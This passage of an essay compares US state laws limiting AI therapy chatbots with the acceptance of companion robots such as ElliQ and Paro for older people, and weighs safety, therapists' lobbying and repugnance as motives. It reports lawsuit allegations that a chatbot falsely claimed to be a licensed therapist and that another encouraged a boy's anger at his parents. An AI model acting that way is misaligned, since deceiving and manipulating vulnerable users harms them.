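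The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This ban probably doesn't cover general chatbots. The bill also forbids companies to suggest that any AI system can provide such care, and sets fines of up to $15,000. Therapists may not use AI directly with patients. Governor Joe Lombardo signed the bill on 5 June 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025).

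Maine's *LD 2082* became law on 13 April 2026. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice (Becker's Behavioral Health), so the state handles it much like a misleading advertisement.

Other states are considering similar laws. Pennsylvania's proposed House Bill 1993 borrows much of its language from the Illinois law (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, January 2026). A broader California bill, Senate Bill (SB) 903, would have banned advertising companion chatbots as therapy and restricted what AI could do in clinics, including the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs help. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The same day, he vetoed a bill to protect clinicians who override an AI system's recommendation (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical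 judgment in the law*, 2026). California's existing law still bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a health care licence.

A 2025 Utah law allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information.

### Patient safety, protected jobs or repugnance

Patient safety is the reason legislators give most often. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes an allegation in the Setzer lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In another lawsuit, the parents of an autistic boy in Texas say a fictional psychologist on the same service encouraged his anger at them, telling him it was as if his "entire childhood" had been stolen. The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) mentions suicide in its statement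 of purpose.

Impersonation is a serious problem, but a law against it would be enough. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that expresses compassion in italicized text, above a small-print notice that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Tennessee's law seems aimed at products like this. To justify the broader bans on safety grounds, legislators would need to think that AI therapy is dangerous even when everyone knows it is AI.

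The evidence that therapy chatbots work is mixed. According to the Californian analysis, early studies found small to moderate improvements in symptoms, about half the effect of ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly among people with mild or moderate problems. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported better results for Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies. In their trial of 210 adults, participants with depression who used it for four weeks reported a 51 percent fall in symptoms on average, a much larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. However, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which would be hard to do for an app with a million customers. Nevada and Illinois passed their bans within five months of those results, when a legislator could reasonably have wanted more evidence that the chatbots worked.

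How a law treats products that prove safe is therefore more informative than its stated purpose. Illinois makes no exception for such products. Vermont allows AI therapy in approved research studies, and lets patients use software cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. California's SB 903 would have exempted FDA-approved tools used as approved. Vermont's and California's exceptions are consistent with a concern about safety. Illinois's blanket rule is harder to explain that way, although its legislators may have expected to amend it when good products appeared.

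There is unusually direct evidence that Illinois banned AI therapy partly to protect a profession. In the press release *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) says the act will protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of thousands of providers. In a longer version of the release, the state's social workers' association calls the act a win for "professional integrity". IDFPR (2025) also reports that both chambers passed the act unanimously.

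The same association's Nevada chapter, NASW-NV, is even more open about its role. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, it calls the law "A Profession-Led Victory", thanks its lobbyist by name, and tells members that their dues helped pay for the campaign and that they helped draft the bill. In California, associations of therapists and psychologists also sponsored SB 903, together with a health workers' union. CalMatters reports that supporters wanted to protect professionals from displacement as well as patients from harm.

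The laws also benefit therapists. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, as more than a quarter of surveyed psychiatrists already do for their notes, but companies may not use it to compete with them. Therapists concerned only with their income would want much the same law as conscientious therapists who had read the Texas boy's transcripts, and therapists often have both motives.

Medical interests were also divided in California. The state's medical and hospital associations opposed SB 903, as did the technology trade group TechNet. The bill would have made hospitals change how they assess new patients, while therapists had jobs to protect. The opposition persuaded few legislators, given the 74–1 vote, but the bill still failed to become law, unlike Illinois's.

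Repugnance is the hardest of the three explanations to isolate. NASW-NV says that therapy is "a professional relationship, not a product", and an opponent of kidney sales could make the same kind of objection. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, said that AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself", according to his office. These statements would still make sense if every chatbot were safe. But therapy is already a product in the ordinary sense, since therapists charge by the hour, so the association objects to who sells it and on what terms.

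The bans also allow most of what someone who objects on principle would dislike. No state stops an adult from confiding in a general chatbot, which is unlicensed and can offer comfort at any hour. Eriksson and colleagues' participants also preferred emotional support from AI to an AI psychologist, but they called the psychologist risky far more often, so a legislator who cared only about safety could have made the same distinction.

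Fear of harm best explains the timing of these laws, and therapists' influence best explains why the strictest ones require a licensed human even if the chatbot works. Repugnance may have made the bans easy to vote for, since few constituents were likely to complain. But Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. If the FDA approves a chatbot for depression, Vermont patients will be able to get it through a professional, and Illinois will have to decide whether to change its law.

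### Companion robots for the old

New York's Office for the Aging was giving older people a robot that befriends them while the state was moving towards a law against AI that befriends children. In 2022 the office began distributing ElliQ, a talking tabletop device made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, to more than 800 older adults, many of whom lived alone. ElliQ starts conversations unprompted, remembers what its owner has said, and suggests exercise or a call to a relative.

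In 2023 the office announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among users, probably meaning that 95 percent of those surveyed said they felt less lonely. It also reported that users interacted with the device more than 30 times a day, six days a week. There was no comparison group. People who disliked ElliQ may have returned or declined it, and grateful recipients may have given favorable answers to the agency that supplied it.

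The programme does not seem to have met any organised protest. Several of ElliQ's main features, including its memory and its questions about how people feel, would break New York's new rules if the user were 15, so state officials don't seem to think that affection from a machine is wrong in itself. Either they trust an 80-year-old to decide for herself, or they think she has less to lose.

Better evidence comes from a trial of Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch and sound. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested it in 28 Australian nursing homes with 415 residents who had dementia. Some residents spent time with Paro, others had the same seal with its robotic functions off, and the rest received usual care. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one, and those with the working seal showed more pleasure than those who received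 usual care. But in several respects the switched-off seal did almost as well, so part of the benefit came from having something soft to hold.

Paro has also attracted objections on principle. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robot companions comfort old people mainly by deceiving them about whether anybody cares. This objection is stronger for people with dementia than for ElliQ's users, because a resident who believes the seal is alive can't agree to the illusion. The objection has stayed mostly in ethics journals, and governments have continued to buy the robots. South Korean local authorities have given thousands of lonely older people an AI doll called Hyodol, which speaks like a young grandchild. China's regulator, by contrast, briefly proposed banning simulated relatives for the elderly, which Hyodol closely resembles.

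Complaints about care robots often come from the people who have to operate them. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese nursing home that tried Paro, a lifting machine called Hug and the humanoid robot Pepper. He found a performance-based objection, which was that the robots tended to create work because somebody had to move, clean and supervise them. Staff gradually stopped using them.

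### Nursing and childcare

Nursing falls between therapy and elder care. Nurses have strong unions, a licence and a protected title, and they have campaigned against AI. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association demonstrated outside a Kaiser Permanente medical centre in San Francisco, arguing that hospitals were introducing untested systems that could override nurses' judgment. But the hospitals that employ nurses want the technology. Oregon's 2025 law only bars any "nonhuman entity", including AI, from using the title of nurse. Software may still monitor patients or recommend treatment under another name. Such laws give nurses some protection against software being presented as a nurse, but little against employers that want to cut nursing jobs.

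No law yet appears to name AI caregivers for children. The closest provision is in Nevada's therapy law, which stops public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. California's moratorium on AI chatbot toys concerns products that might keep a child company but do not take responsibility for the child as a caregiver does.

Existing law makes an AI nursery almost impossible. American states set a minimum ratio of adults to children in licensed childcare centres, and a robot does not count as an adult. These rules are much older than modern AI, so they can't be evidence of repugnance towards it. There is also little to ban, because no company sells a robot that can safely look after a toddler alone.

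Childcare is an untested case for the theory. Childcare workers are poorly paid and have much weaker professional associations than therapists, so they could not easily lobby for a ban, but parents could. If a capable robot nanny went on sale and states quickly banned it without much pressure from childcare workers, that would be strong evidence that repugnance drove the ban. The states would also have to reject safety trials, since parents' first objection would be about safety.

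### Shortage, lobbying and assistance

Governments usually justify care robots by pointing to a shortage of carers. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Few people will campaign against a companion robot when the alternative is leaving an elderly person alone.

But a shortage of workers can't explain the difference between elder care and therapy. TechNet's California director told CalMatters that every county in the state lacks mental health workers and that SB 903 would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of people who need help. Legislators still passed the bill almost unanimously. Both sides can cite a shortage, because it makes AI more useful but also makes untreated patients easier for a bad product to reach.

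Lobbying explains more of the difference. Therapists' associations drafted bills, paid lobbyists and testified. The witness list for Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) includes the head of the state's social workers' association. New York's home care aides are organised too, in one of the state's largest unions, but ElliQ takes none of their work because it can't wash anybody, cook or help a person out of bed. Therapists, by contrast, face a product meant to do the central part of their job at a much lower price.

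Calling a product an assistant therefore protects it from backlash only if it actually assists. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots tended to employ more care workers on flexible contracts and have less difficulty keeping staff. Workers had little reason to oppose robots that came with extra hiring. Therapists similarly accept AI that writes their notes.

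How a product is described still matters when the conversation is the same. ElliQ may ask an old man why he sounds sad and try to cheer him up. If its maker sold that service in Illinois as therapy for depression, a licensed professional would have to conduct it. If ElliQ is sold as a companion, the service probably doesn't need a professional, even if ElliQ says the same words and does him as much good or harm.

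Japan has begun to test how far this acceptance extends. Since 2024 it has let some care homes employ 0.9 care workers for every three residents, instead of one, if they use monitoring sensors and other technology and can show that care has not suffered. The change is small, but it lets homes use technology in place of some staff. If protests grow as the required number of care workers falls, surveys of workers, residents and families could show whether they object to the machines or to having fewer care workers.
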